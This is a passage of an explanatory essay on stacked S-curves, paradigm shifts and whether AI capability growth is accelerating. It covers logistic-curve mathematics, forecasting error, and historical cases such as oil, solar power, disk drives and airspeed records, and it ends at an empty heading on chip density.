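# Stacked S-curves, paradigm shifts and the question of whether AI breakthroughs are accelerating

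## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at a ceiling. Engineers and economists use S-curves to describe how a single technology improves, and they explain long runs of progress by stacking several of them. As one technology nears its ceiling, a better one takes over and begins its own S-curve, so overall performance keeps rising. In aircraft, for example, propellers gave way to turbojets and turbojets to ramjets, and each type improved until its design allowed little further gain. Writers on artificial intelligence use the same model, and some also make the stronger claim that the breakthroughs which begin new curves are coming at an accelerating pace. The best-known version of that claim is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument that each paradigm shift follows sooner than the last.

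In everyday argument, sceptics of AI forecasts say that every exponential turns into an S-curve (also called a sigmoid), and believers reply that a new S-curve always begins. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts the sceptics' premise. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially only until few people remain to infect. But he objects that the curve need not bend at the moment someone looks at the graph. The sceptics can likewise accept that new curves do begin. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat recent AI progress as two S-curves multiplied together, one for basic language models and a later one for models trained to reason step by step. On their account, the later curve took over as the earlier one flattened, and exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop.

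So the slogans are compatible, and the two camps disagree about whether the next curve will start soon enough, and climb high enough, to make up for the one that is flattening. Two publications from the same Stanford institute show how easily people can talk past each other on this question. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) opened its list of findings by saying that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Seven months later, the expert panel for the institute's five-yearly AI100 study concluded that scaling was reaching its limits. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, explains scaling as building AI with ever more computing power and data, and gives the panel's reasons, which are that new high-quality data is running short and the computing power costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller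 models and more time to reason. Both statements can be true, because the first is about what AI systems can do and the second is about a single method of improving them.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate is constant. Superexponential growth has a rising percentage rate. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. In the invented figures below, all four quantities start at 1. The linear quantity gains 1 per period, and the exponential one doubles. The superexponential one grows by 100% in the first period, 110% in the second, 120% in the third, and so on. The S-curve almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100.

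| Period | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 128 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 895 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 91 |

At period 2 the last three columns differ by a few per cent, less than the error in most measurements of technology. By period 10 they differ by a factor of eighty. Someone with only the early rows cannot tell which column the data belong to, and much of the dispute about AI comes from this.

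The shapes are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Counting how many times each quantity doubles between one row of the table and the next shows the same differences. The exponential column doubles twice each time, so its graph is a straight line. The superexponential column doubles 2.1 times, then 2.3, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0, so its line bends upwards. The S-curve column doubles 2.0 times, then 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, so its line bends downwards. Linear growth also bends downwards on this scale, so a downward bend shows that exponential growth has ended, but not that a ceiling is near.

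The choice of scale also decides what "accelerating" means. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains exponential growth as a number that "keeps going up faster", which is also true of superexponential growth and of the first half of any S-curve. In this loose sense every exponential accelerates, since each doubling adds more than the one before. In the stricter sense, growth accelerates only if its percentage rate is rising. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, applies the strict sense to one of its main measures, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and tests whether the line bends upwards.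 The candidates range from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve, a superexponential whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In a study of this kind, "no acceleration" can mean that capability is still doubling at regular intervals, but a reader who has the loose sense in mind may take it to mean stagnation.

Each shape has a possible cause in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If returns diminish so sharply that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could in principle become superexponential, though such growth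 usually slows long before it reaches infinity, resulting in an S-curve.

### Performance and adoption

People use "S-curve" to describe either a technology's performance, such as an aircraft's speed or the length of task an AI model can finish, or its adoption, the share of people or firms that use it. Adoption has a known ceiling, because at most 100% of a population can adopt a product. Metcalfe (2005), an economist of innovation, notes that the logistic curve, the most common formula for an S-curve, is only one of a family of curves that summarise the spread of innovations about equally well. A performance ceiling is much harder to find. Engineering theory sometimes provides one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how capable an AI system can become.

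Adoption and performance can grow at different rates. According to Stanford HAI, 53% of the population was using generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Yet the United States, which together with China produces most of the leading models, ranks 24th in the world for adoption, at 28.3%. A technology could also go on spreading for years after it stopped improving. The institute's sentence about accelerating capability adds "and reaching more people than ever", and the evidence given for it combines test scores with the share of organisations that use AI, although only the test scores bear on whether capability is accelerating.

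A test score cannot exceed 100%, so progress on any fixed test must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Ge and colleagues explain that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon for this reason. The measure has no built-in ceiling because a task can always be longer.

### The stages of recent AI

Discussions of AI breakthroughs often refer to the same few stages. In deep learning, a program trains an artificial neural network with many layers by adjusting millions or billions of numerical connections until the network gives good answers on examples. Its modern era began in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others and processes the words in parallel, which made training on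 enormous amounts of text practical.

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing. Scaling meant pretraining larger networks on more data with more computing power. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. In learning from human feedback, which came next, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model further to give the kind people prefer. This method turned text predictors into usable chatbots around 2022. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

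### Paradigms and breakthroughs

A paradigm here is a shared way of solving a class of technical problems, within which ordinary improvement takes place. A breakthrough is an advance that opens a new paradigm, and so starts a new S-curve. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) proposes that a technology's life cycle runs from the breakthrough that opens a new territory to the next major barrier. Research yields large gains at first and smaller ones as the territory fills up, which gives the performance curve its S shape.

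His best example is steel. Converting pig iron into steel in bulk takes temperatures above about 1,540°C. When furnaces reached 1,300°C, another 50 degrees was worth little because it made no new industry possible. The step from 1,500 to 1,550 degrees was the same size, but it was a breakthrough of enormous value because it crossed the threshold for making steel in bulk. Henry Bessemer achieved it in the 1850s by blowing air through the molten iron.

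AI has no known melting point of this kind, so people have to judge which advances crossed a threshold, and their judgments differ. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. If large language models are dated to 2022, these breakthroughs are about five years apart. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another of his Astral Codex Ten essays, Alexander lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the large language model as a single landmark in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps in his list shrink from seven years to five to two. Whether breakthroughs look evenly spaced or accelerating therefore depends on whether the latest entries count as new paradigms or as improvements to an old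 one.

A single entry may also cover more than one advance. Epoch AI cautions that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, because several things changed within a few months: developers spent more computing power on each answer, they relied more heavily on reward-based training, and models began to write out their reasoning. These changes could be counted as one breakthrough or three. Some such questions may be settled, but only in hindsight. Lu and colleagues concede that neither citation patterns nor peer reviewers' verdicts reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle.

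### Three readings of "breakthroughs are accelerating"

Even with an agreed list of breakthroughs, the claim could have three meanings, none of which implies another. It could mean that breakthroughs arrive more often, that each one adds more than the last, or that measured capability rises faster.

A made-up capability index shows why. In the first case, successive breakthroughs are followed by gaps of eight, four and two years, and add eight, four and two points over those gaps. Breakthroughs become more frequent but smaller, and the index rises by one point a year throughout. In the second case, the order is reversed, with gaps of two, four and eight years and gains of two, four and eight points. Breakthroughs become larger but rarer, and the index still rises by one point a year. In a third case, a breakthrough worth four points arrives every four years, while ordinary improvement, funded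 by growing budgets, adds nothing in the first period, one point a year in the second and two points a year in the third. The index then rises by one, two and three points a year in those periods, although breakthroughs become neither more frequent nor larger.

Something like the last case has happened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, against roughly 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. By that measure, progress had sped up by around half. He also noted that progress had involved no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. He made this judgement in August 2025, from a few months of data, but it shows that an observer can accept the claim about speed and find no support for the claim about size.

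"Size" also needs a unit. Lu and colleagues report that each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas in computer science and was followed by a steeper decline, though they call the evidence on large language models too thin to be definitive. They count as ideas the nouns that recur in the abstracts of research papers. That count can show how much a breakthrough gave researchers to write about, but not how much more capable it made the machines, which is what most people who make the claim mean.

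Speed is the easiest of the three to measure, but the answer depends on the measure used. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with clear right answers overstate AI systems' abilities. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. METR has reported an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR's finding relies on Anthropic's private capability index and on data that outsiders cannot check. Both findings could be right, since Naam's concerns the length of everyday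 research tasks at other companies.

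## The mathematics of one S-curve and of a stack

### The logistic curve

The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write it in a form that keeps the three apart. Without their extra term for a starting level, the formula is

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

Here t is time and e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. The ceiling, A, is the level that the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint, M, is the date on which the curve reaches half its ceiling. A logistic curve also rises fastest on that date, so its midpoint is its inflection point. The width, W, sets how long the rise takes. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling lasts about 4.4 widths, so a technology with a width of two years makes that climb in just under nine years.

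The S shape comes from a rule about growth, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, take as their starting point:

growth per year = (1/W) × L × (1 − L/A)

The first two terms alone would give exponential growth, as when bacteria divide and the new bacteria divide in turn. The bracket reduces the percentage growth rate by 1% at 1% of the ceiling, by half at half the ceiling, and by 90% at 90% of the ceiling. A logistic curve is therefore never strictly exponential, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start, though at first by too little to notice.

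### Why early data hardly constrain the ceiling

The ceiling affects a logistic curve's growth only by slowing it, and early on it slows it very little. The invented example below has three logistic curves that differ only in their ceilings. All three start at 1 and at first almost double in every period.

| Period | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
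| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 99 | 943 | 6,210 |

At period 4 the second and third curves differ by just over 1%, although one will end up ten times as high as the other. The first curve has begun to fall behind, and a forecaster with excellent data might notice.

Forecasting is harder than even the table suggests, because the table holds the early growth rate fixed and a real forecaster has to estimate it as well. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 could start at 1.02 instead of 1 and grow at first by 94% per period instead of 100%. Its slower early growth would keep it within 4% of the curve whose ceiling is 100 up to period 4, despite the tenfold difference in ceilings. By period 10 it would have reached 441, against 91.

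According to Sandberg and colleagues, early data points determine the growth rate well and the ceiling badly, while points after the inflection do the reverse. Noisy measurement may not be the only problem, because a real process need not slow as gradually as the logistic rule assumes. They construct a family of S-curves in which nothing slows growth until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Curves in this family with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 can be identical at first, in which case even unlimited perfect early measurements could not tell them apart. Something similar may happen when a new product spreads first among enthusiasts and only later among everyone else, since sales to enthusiasts may contain no information about how the rest of the population will behave.

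They also tested how much knowing the growth rate helps a forecaster. They took five points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random noise, estimated the ceiling from the noisy points, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, so knowing the underlying process clearly helps. But the averages make the method look more reliable than it is, because a real forecaster gets only one trial and the estimation procedure excluded any ceiling above 2 from the start.

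The implied ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. The logistic curve rises fastest at 50% of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another popular S-curve, rises fastest at about 37%. If growth is fastest when a quantity reaches 100, the logistic implies a ceiling of 200 and the Gompertz a ceiling of about 272. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends, and notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve and that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

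### How large the error is

The best-known estimates of the error come from a simulation study by the physicist Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker, reported in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). They generated data from logistic curves, added random errors, and fitted some 35,000 curves to the results. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) restates the rule with 95% confidence, so the exact confidence level is uncertain.

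Modis later applied the study's tables to energy data up to 2018 in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024). The table below follows that paper, and "coverage" is how far up the fitted curve the data reach.

| Series | Coverage | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from conventional wells, running total | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
| World energy consumption per year | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
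| US oil from fracking, running total | 30% | ±30% | 95% |

These margins are too narrow for most forecasts of technology. The simulated data came from logistic curves, so the margins hold only if the real process is also logistic. Forecasters also can't observe coverage directly, because it is the present level divided by the ceiling they are trying to estimate. If the true ceiling for fracking is twice the fitted one, the data covered 15% of the curve, not 30%, and the margin should have been wider.

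Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warned in 2007 that any fitting program will make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, though he pointed out that this was within the error he should have expected.

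Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency in other people's forecasts. A typical fit puts the inflection point close to the present, which for a logistic curve means guessing that the ceiling is about twice the current level. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the growth meets strong resistance early. They cite a peer-reviewed study from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

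An S-curve can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French case numbers from March 2020, adding and removing days at either end. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, meaning the curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data, yet the extrapolations were highly sensitive to the last data point. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, even from error-free artificial data. Certainty improves later, but according to *Beyond S-curves* (2022), by the time an S-curve is far enough along to give a reliable fit, most of the development has already happened and the forecast is of little use.

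### The solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency's solar power projections are the standard example of forecasters predicting a bend too soon. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a chart by A. E. Hoekstra, describes how the agency repeatedly projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that solar installation would level off after a year of strong growth, while installation kept growing at the same rate.

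These projections have the shape that Sandberg and colleagues warn about. If yearly solar installation stops rising, total capacity is growing as fast as it ever will, so it is at its inflection point. A forecaster who predicts every year that installation is about to level off therefore places the inflection point in the present every year. If yearly installation in fact doubles every three years, a forecast that holds it flat gives half the actual amount after three years and a quarter after six.

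The example is limited evidence about S-curves. The agency bases its projections on assumptions about policy and costs, not on logistic curves fitted to past installation, so its record shows only that cautious experts can repeatedly make the same mistake about one technology. A collection of trends that continued also leaves out those that flattened. The same essay describes one of these, the airspeed record, and extrapolating it exponentially would have given badly wrong forecasts.

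### When a stack adds up to an exponential

Now let one technology follow another. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling r times as high as the last, that their midpoints are T years apart, and that all have the same width. Write g(t) for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at year 0. Technology number n then contributes r^n × g(t − nT), and the total is

f(t) = … + r^(−1) g(t + T) + g(t) + r g(t − T) + r² g(t − 2T) + …

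with terms running indefinitely in both directions. After T years each technology stands where its predecessor stood before, only r times as high. The whole sum has therefore kept its form and grown by the factor r:

f(t + T) = r f(t)

This is exponential growth. The number of doublings in T years is ln r / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the doubling time is T ln 2 / ln r. If ceilings rise tenfold and midpoints are ten years apart, the doubling time is 10 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about three years.

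The equation relates only dates T years apart, and the growth rate can vary between them. Consider the tenfold, ten-year stack with a width of two years, measured in units of the ceiling of the technology whose midpoint falls in year 0. The total is 0.68 in year 0, 1.85 in year 5 and 6.8 in year 10. It grows by a factor of 2.7 in the first five years and 3.7 in the next five, whereas a steady exponential would grow by a factor of about 3.2 each time. With a width of one year, the factors are 1.9 and 5.2, and the separate steps would be easy to see. A smooth exponential record therefore suggests that the curves underneath it, if there are any, overlap considerably.

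The sum also has to converge, meaning that it must add up to a finite number. Old technologies cause no difficulty as long as r is greater than 1, because their ceilings shrink towards zero as one goes back in time. Future technologies are the harder case. Each has a ceiling r times as high as the one before, but it is also T years further from its midpoint, which makes its present contribution smaller by a factor of about e^(T/W). The distant terms fade only if the second effect outweighs the first:

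r < e^(T/W), or equivalently W < T / ln r

In the example the width must be less than 4.3 years, so a technology may take at most about 19 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This condition means that each technology must at first grow faster than the stack as a whole. Otherwise technologies that nobody will invent for centuries would dominate today's total. No real stack contains infinitely many technologies, but the condition still helps check whether a proposed stack makes sense.

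The derivation works for any shape of g, including a sudden jump, as long as the sum converges. The exponential comes from the constant ratio between ceilings and the constant gap between midpoints, so an exponential record does not prove that the underlying technologies followed S-curves. The derivation also works if f(t) is the largest term instead of the sum. That version suits aircraft, because a jet does not add its speed to a propeller's, and performance is that of the best technology available. In the tenfold stack the sum and the largest term differ little, because all the older ceilings together come to only a ninth of the newest one.

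The doubling time also depends on r and T together, so we cannot tell from the growth rate alone whether breakthroughs are rare and large or frequent and modest. The doubling time is three years whether the ceiling rises 10-fold every ten years, 100-fold every twenty or 3.2-fold every five.

### Equal ceilings and shrinking gaps

If every technology has the same ceiling, the stack grows linearly once the early technologies have matured, because each interval of T years adds one more ceiling to the total. The percentage growth per interval keeps falling. The tenth technology adds about 11% to the nine before it, and the hundredth adds about 1%. If each ceiling exceeds the last by a fixed amount, the total grows roughly as the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than any exponential. A steady supply of new S-curves therefore sustains exponential growth only if each ceiling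 is higher than the last by a roughly constant factor.

Growth can also be faster than exponential if the gaps between technologies shrink. Suppose the first gap lasts ten years and each later gap is half as long as the one before. The gaps are then 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and so on, and their sum never exceeds 20 years. In general, if the first gap is T and each later gap is q times the one before, with q below 1, the gaps add up to T / (1 − q), so infinitely many technologies arrive before a fixed date. If the gaps halve and each ceiling is also twice the last, the total doubles every time the remaining time halves. This is hyperbolic growth, with a total proportional to 1 divided by the time left, and mathematicians call the final date a singularity. Halving gaps would produce a singularity even if the ceilings were equal, though the total would grow far more slowly as that date approached.

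Richard Coren uses the term "logistic escalation" for a series of S-curves that follow one another faster and faster. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen argues more broadly that progress tends to accelerate over the long term, and that its ups and downs only give an impression of regular cycles. He attributes the acceleration to more efficient technology, which speeds up the next round of research and frees more time and energy for it. He extrapolates a hyperbolic model of this process to a singularity around 2040.

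In such a series, the widths must shrink along with the gaps, so each technology has to mature faster than the last. If every curve kept the same width, each of the infinitely many curves just before the final date would already contribute something today, making the total infinite. In the halving example, the tenth gap lasts about a week, and a technology would have to go from its first results to near its ceiling within days. A mechanism like Heylighen's might shorten gaps and widths for some time, but anyone who uses the formula to forecast a date has to explain why it would keep doing so when the steps take days and then minutes.

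### Multiplying curves instead of adding them

Ge and colleagues multiply their S-curves, on the grounds that reasoning needs a strong base model to work on and then makes that model much more useful. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a product of k logistic curves. Each has a ceiling of 1 and a width of 1, and their midpoints are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. The theorem divides the history of the product into three stages. Before time 0, which is one interval before the first midpoint, it grows like e^(kx), where x is time. From then until the last midpoint it follows roughly

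exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and after the last midpoint it levels off, somewhere between a quarter of its ceiling and the whole of it.

This is because percentage growth rates (measured continuously) add when quantities multiply. The growth rate of a logistic curve of width 1 starts at 1 per unit of time, drops to half that at the midpoint, and ends near zero. The growth rate of the product is therefore close to the number of curves that have not yet reached their midpoints, and it can only fall, since each curve's own growth rate only falls. With four curves spaced four units apart, it is about 3.9 shortly before the first midpoint, 3.0 between the first and second, 2.0 between the second and third, 1.0 between the third and fourth, and about 0.1 shortly after the last.

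Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as exponential growth whose base decays. Strictly speaking, such growth is already slowing. A product of this kind can look fairly straight on a logarithmic scale over a short stretch, but it can never bend upwards, so this version of the model cannot account for a measured trend that does.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the list of technologies is finite. This alone implies a plateau, because a product of k curves that each have a ceiling also has a ceiling. The theorem does not determine whether k is two or two hundred. Ge and colleagues accept this. They write that judging whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning requires knowledge of the field, and they leave that judgment to others.

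The other, less obvious assumption is that all k technologies contribute growth from the start, including those whose midpoints are far in the future. Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is tiny but grows at its full percentage rate. A technology that nobody has invented yet therefore holds the product down to a tiny fraction of its eventual level and raises it a little every year, which is why the initial growth rate is k. An uninvented technology should instead multiply the product by 1, leaving it unchanged.

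A factor of the form 1 + γg behaves that way, where g is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and γ measures how much the technology eventually adds. The factor is almost exactly 1 before the technology arrives and rises to 1 + γ as it matures. Ge and colleagues use a factor of this kind for reasoning in the regression they fit to METR's time horizons, so the theorem does not strictly describe that model. Multiplying such factors rather than adding curves greatly changes growth in the middle period. Suppose that γ is 9, so each technology eventually multiplies capability by ten, and that a new one arrives every ten years. Capability then grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years. On a logarithmic scale, each technology adds a step of the same height at equal intervals, so the overall trend is a straight line, just as equal ceilings produced linear growth in the sum.

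In this version, the percentage growth rate stays level on average as long as new technologies keep arriving. It can rise if they arrive faster or add more, and it drops when they stop. The plateau still occurs because the list of technologies is finite, but growth no longer declines steadily beforehand, so a forecaster could not count on years of gradual slowing as a warning that the list was running out. Ge and colleagues also concede that their theory depends on the assumption of multiplication, and that substantial work remains to validate it.

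### Fitting a stack to data

Forecasters fitted stacks of S-curves to data long before the present debate about AI. In the 1990s Perrin Meyer proposed the bi-logistic model for processes that grow, pause and grow again. It adds two logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and width. Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel then developed the Loglet (short for "logistic wavelet") method, which splits a series into as many logistic components as the analyst chooses and plots each on a scale that turns an S-curve into a straight line. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* uses essentially the same formula, a starting level plus a sum of logistic curves. *Forecasting* (2020) gives a simple example, describing the spread of COVID-19 in America from March to July 2020 with two successive logistic steps.

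Such a decomposition can summarize the past well. A series with two waves needs two curves, and their midpoints and widths show when each wave came and how long it lasted. But fit is a poor guide to how many curves there are. Each extra logistic adds three parameters, and the best fit with three curves can never be worse than the best fit with two, since the third ceiling could always be set to zero. A stack of five curves has fifteen parameters, enough to fit most of the random variation in a short series. Statistical penalties for extra parameters discourage the worst overfitting, but they only help to choose between descriptions of data already collected, so they cannot predict a wave that has not started.

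The form of the curves is just as hard to establish. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) tested ten formulas for double S-curves on epidemics of sugarcane smut, a fungal disease. Four were sums of two simpler curves, including the sum of two logistics, and six were generalisations of a single curve. All ten fitted the data closely. A good fit by a sum of two logistics is therefore weak evidence that two separate processes produced the data.

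Modis fitted a single logistic curve to data on world energy consumption since 1860, though he remarked that the data wiggle around it and might be seen as two or three smaller logistic curves. He chose one curve because he thought it would give more reliable long-term forecasts. That may have been sensible, but the data did not require it. He has also noted that a large S-curve can break down into a cascade of smaller ones, in which case the number of curves depends partly on how closely the analyst looks.

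Adding more curves does not remove the ceiling problem. The newest curve is usually the least complete, so its ceiling is the least certain, and in a growing stack that ceiling is also the largest. Any finite sum of logistic curves also levels off at the sum of their ceilings, so a forecast from a fitted stack will end in a plateau whatever the data look like, unless the forecaster adds a curve for which there is no data yet.

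American oil production is an example. According to Modis, total output closely followed a single logistic curve until about 2008, when the curve was roughly 80% complete. That would usually be an excellent basis for a forecast. Then fracking spread. Output from conventional wells kept declining, apart from a temporary rise between 2012 and 2017, after which it returned to its old curve. But by the end of 2015 fracking was producing more oil than conventional wells, and total production was far above the curve. A forecaster in 2007 could have been right about the old technology, within a small and justified margin of error, and still have missed most of what happened next, because that margin covered only uncertainty about the height of the existing curve and not the possibility of a second one. Modis could fit a separate logistic curve to fracking only after fracking had begun.

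Modis calculates that a succession of S-curves is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. For curves of equal width, this puts the midpoints about 5.7 widths apart. The rule may help a company decide when to launch a replacement it already has, but it can't be used to predict when a replacement will exist. Jin and colleagues fit several logistic curves to the history of AI systems, but their forecast holds only if no fundamental innovation emerges. In every version of the stack, the modeller supplies the ratio between ceilings and the gap between midpoints, either from past cases or by assumption. To date the next curve or estimate its height, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the series, such as a known physical limit or a new method that already works in a laboratory.

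## Whether real technologies follow stacked S-curves

*Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, a 1986 book by Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, gives the best-known account of how one S-curve takes over from another. In Foster's account, the newer technology performs worse than the mature one at first but has a higher ceiling and eventually overtakes it, often while the leading firms are still investing in the older technology. Foster plotted performance against research effort, not time. This matters because progress over time can slow for two reasons: the same amount of research may yield less, or people may have stopped doing the research.

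### Disk drives, printers and screens

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the idea on disk drives. The first of his two 1992 papers dealt with components, such as the heads that read and write data, and measured how much data manufacturers could fit on a given area of disk. Across the industry, components improved along S-curves. But the expected limit of the older heads kept moving, because some firms kept refining them well past the point where others had given up. Firms that switched early to the next type of head gained no clear advantage over those that stayed with the older one. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology is maturing can cause the slowdown it predicts, because firms that believe it move their engineers elsewhere.

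In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had the attacker's advantage Foster described in new architectures, meaning new ways of putting the components together, but not in the components themselves. The main architectural change was to smaller disk drives. These held too little data for the owners of large computers, so drive makers first sold them to builders of smaller computers, who cared more about size. A chart of crossing S-curves plots only one measure of performance, so it doesn't show that the first buyers judged the new technology by a different one.

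Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They objected that some of the evidence for S-curves was circular, because if a technology is called new only when it starts a new S-curve, every new technology will have one. They therefore counted a technology as new only if it worked on a different scientific principle, so laser and inkjet printers counted as separate technologies. They studied 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display screens, desktop printers and data transmission. They measured performance by what mattered in each market, such as storage density, image sharpness or transmission speed.

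A single S-curve described most of these technologies badly. Performance typically stayed flat for years, rose sharply, and then stayed flat again. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, whereas on Foster's account they should cross exactly once. Some unevenness is unavoidable in such data, because the best performance on sale changes only when a manufacturer releases a better product, but that can't easily explain flat periods of many years.

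These results weaken the case for the single S-curve more than the case for the stack, because a stack can grow exponentially whatever shape its individual technologies' curves have. They also undermine judgments of a technology's maturity based on its recent progress. A flat stretch may mean that the technology has reached its ceiling or only that its next improvement has not come yet, and recent progress looks the same in both cases.

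### Airspeed

In 1939 a German propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h. In 1976 the American SR-71, a reconnaissance jet, set a record of about 3,530 km/h, which still stands. Between those dates the record doubled roughly every 17 years. If it had kept doubling at that rate for another fifty years, it would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Each type of engine ran into a physical limit. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, so they approach the speed of sound first, and the propeller then loses thrust. A turbojet uses spinning blades to compress the incoming air. At very high speeds the air is already hot from being squeezed at the intake, and compressing it further would overheat the metal. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to squeeze the air, so it cannot start from rest.

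On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the limit of ramjets at about 3,500 km/h and adds that nobody then had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. He presents this as his understanding, not as research. But pure ramjets can go considerably faster. The figure is closer to the limit that heat imposed on the engines and skin of one aircraft, the SR-71. At high speed, its turbojets sent much of the air around their core and so worked partly like ramjets.

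The second half of his explanation holds up better, because people had already flown faster. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and released, took a pilot to about 7,270 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA flew a small uncrewed aircraft at nearly ten times the speed of sound with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. So the technology for another step existed, at least in experimental form. Although physical limits ended each individual curve, the succession of curves ended for economic reasons. Satellites could take photographs from orbit and missiles could carry warheads, so air forces had little reason to pay for a faster piloted aircraft, and airlines had even less.

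### Chip density

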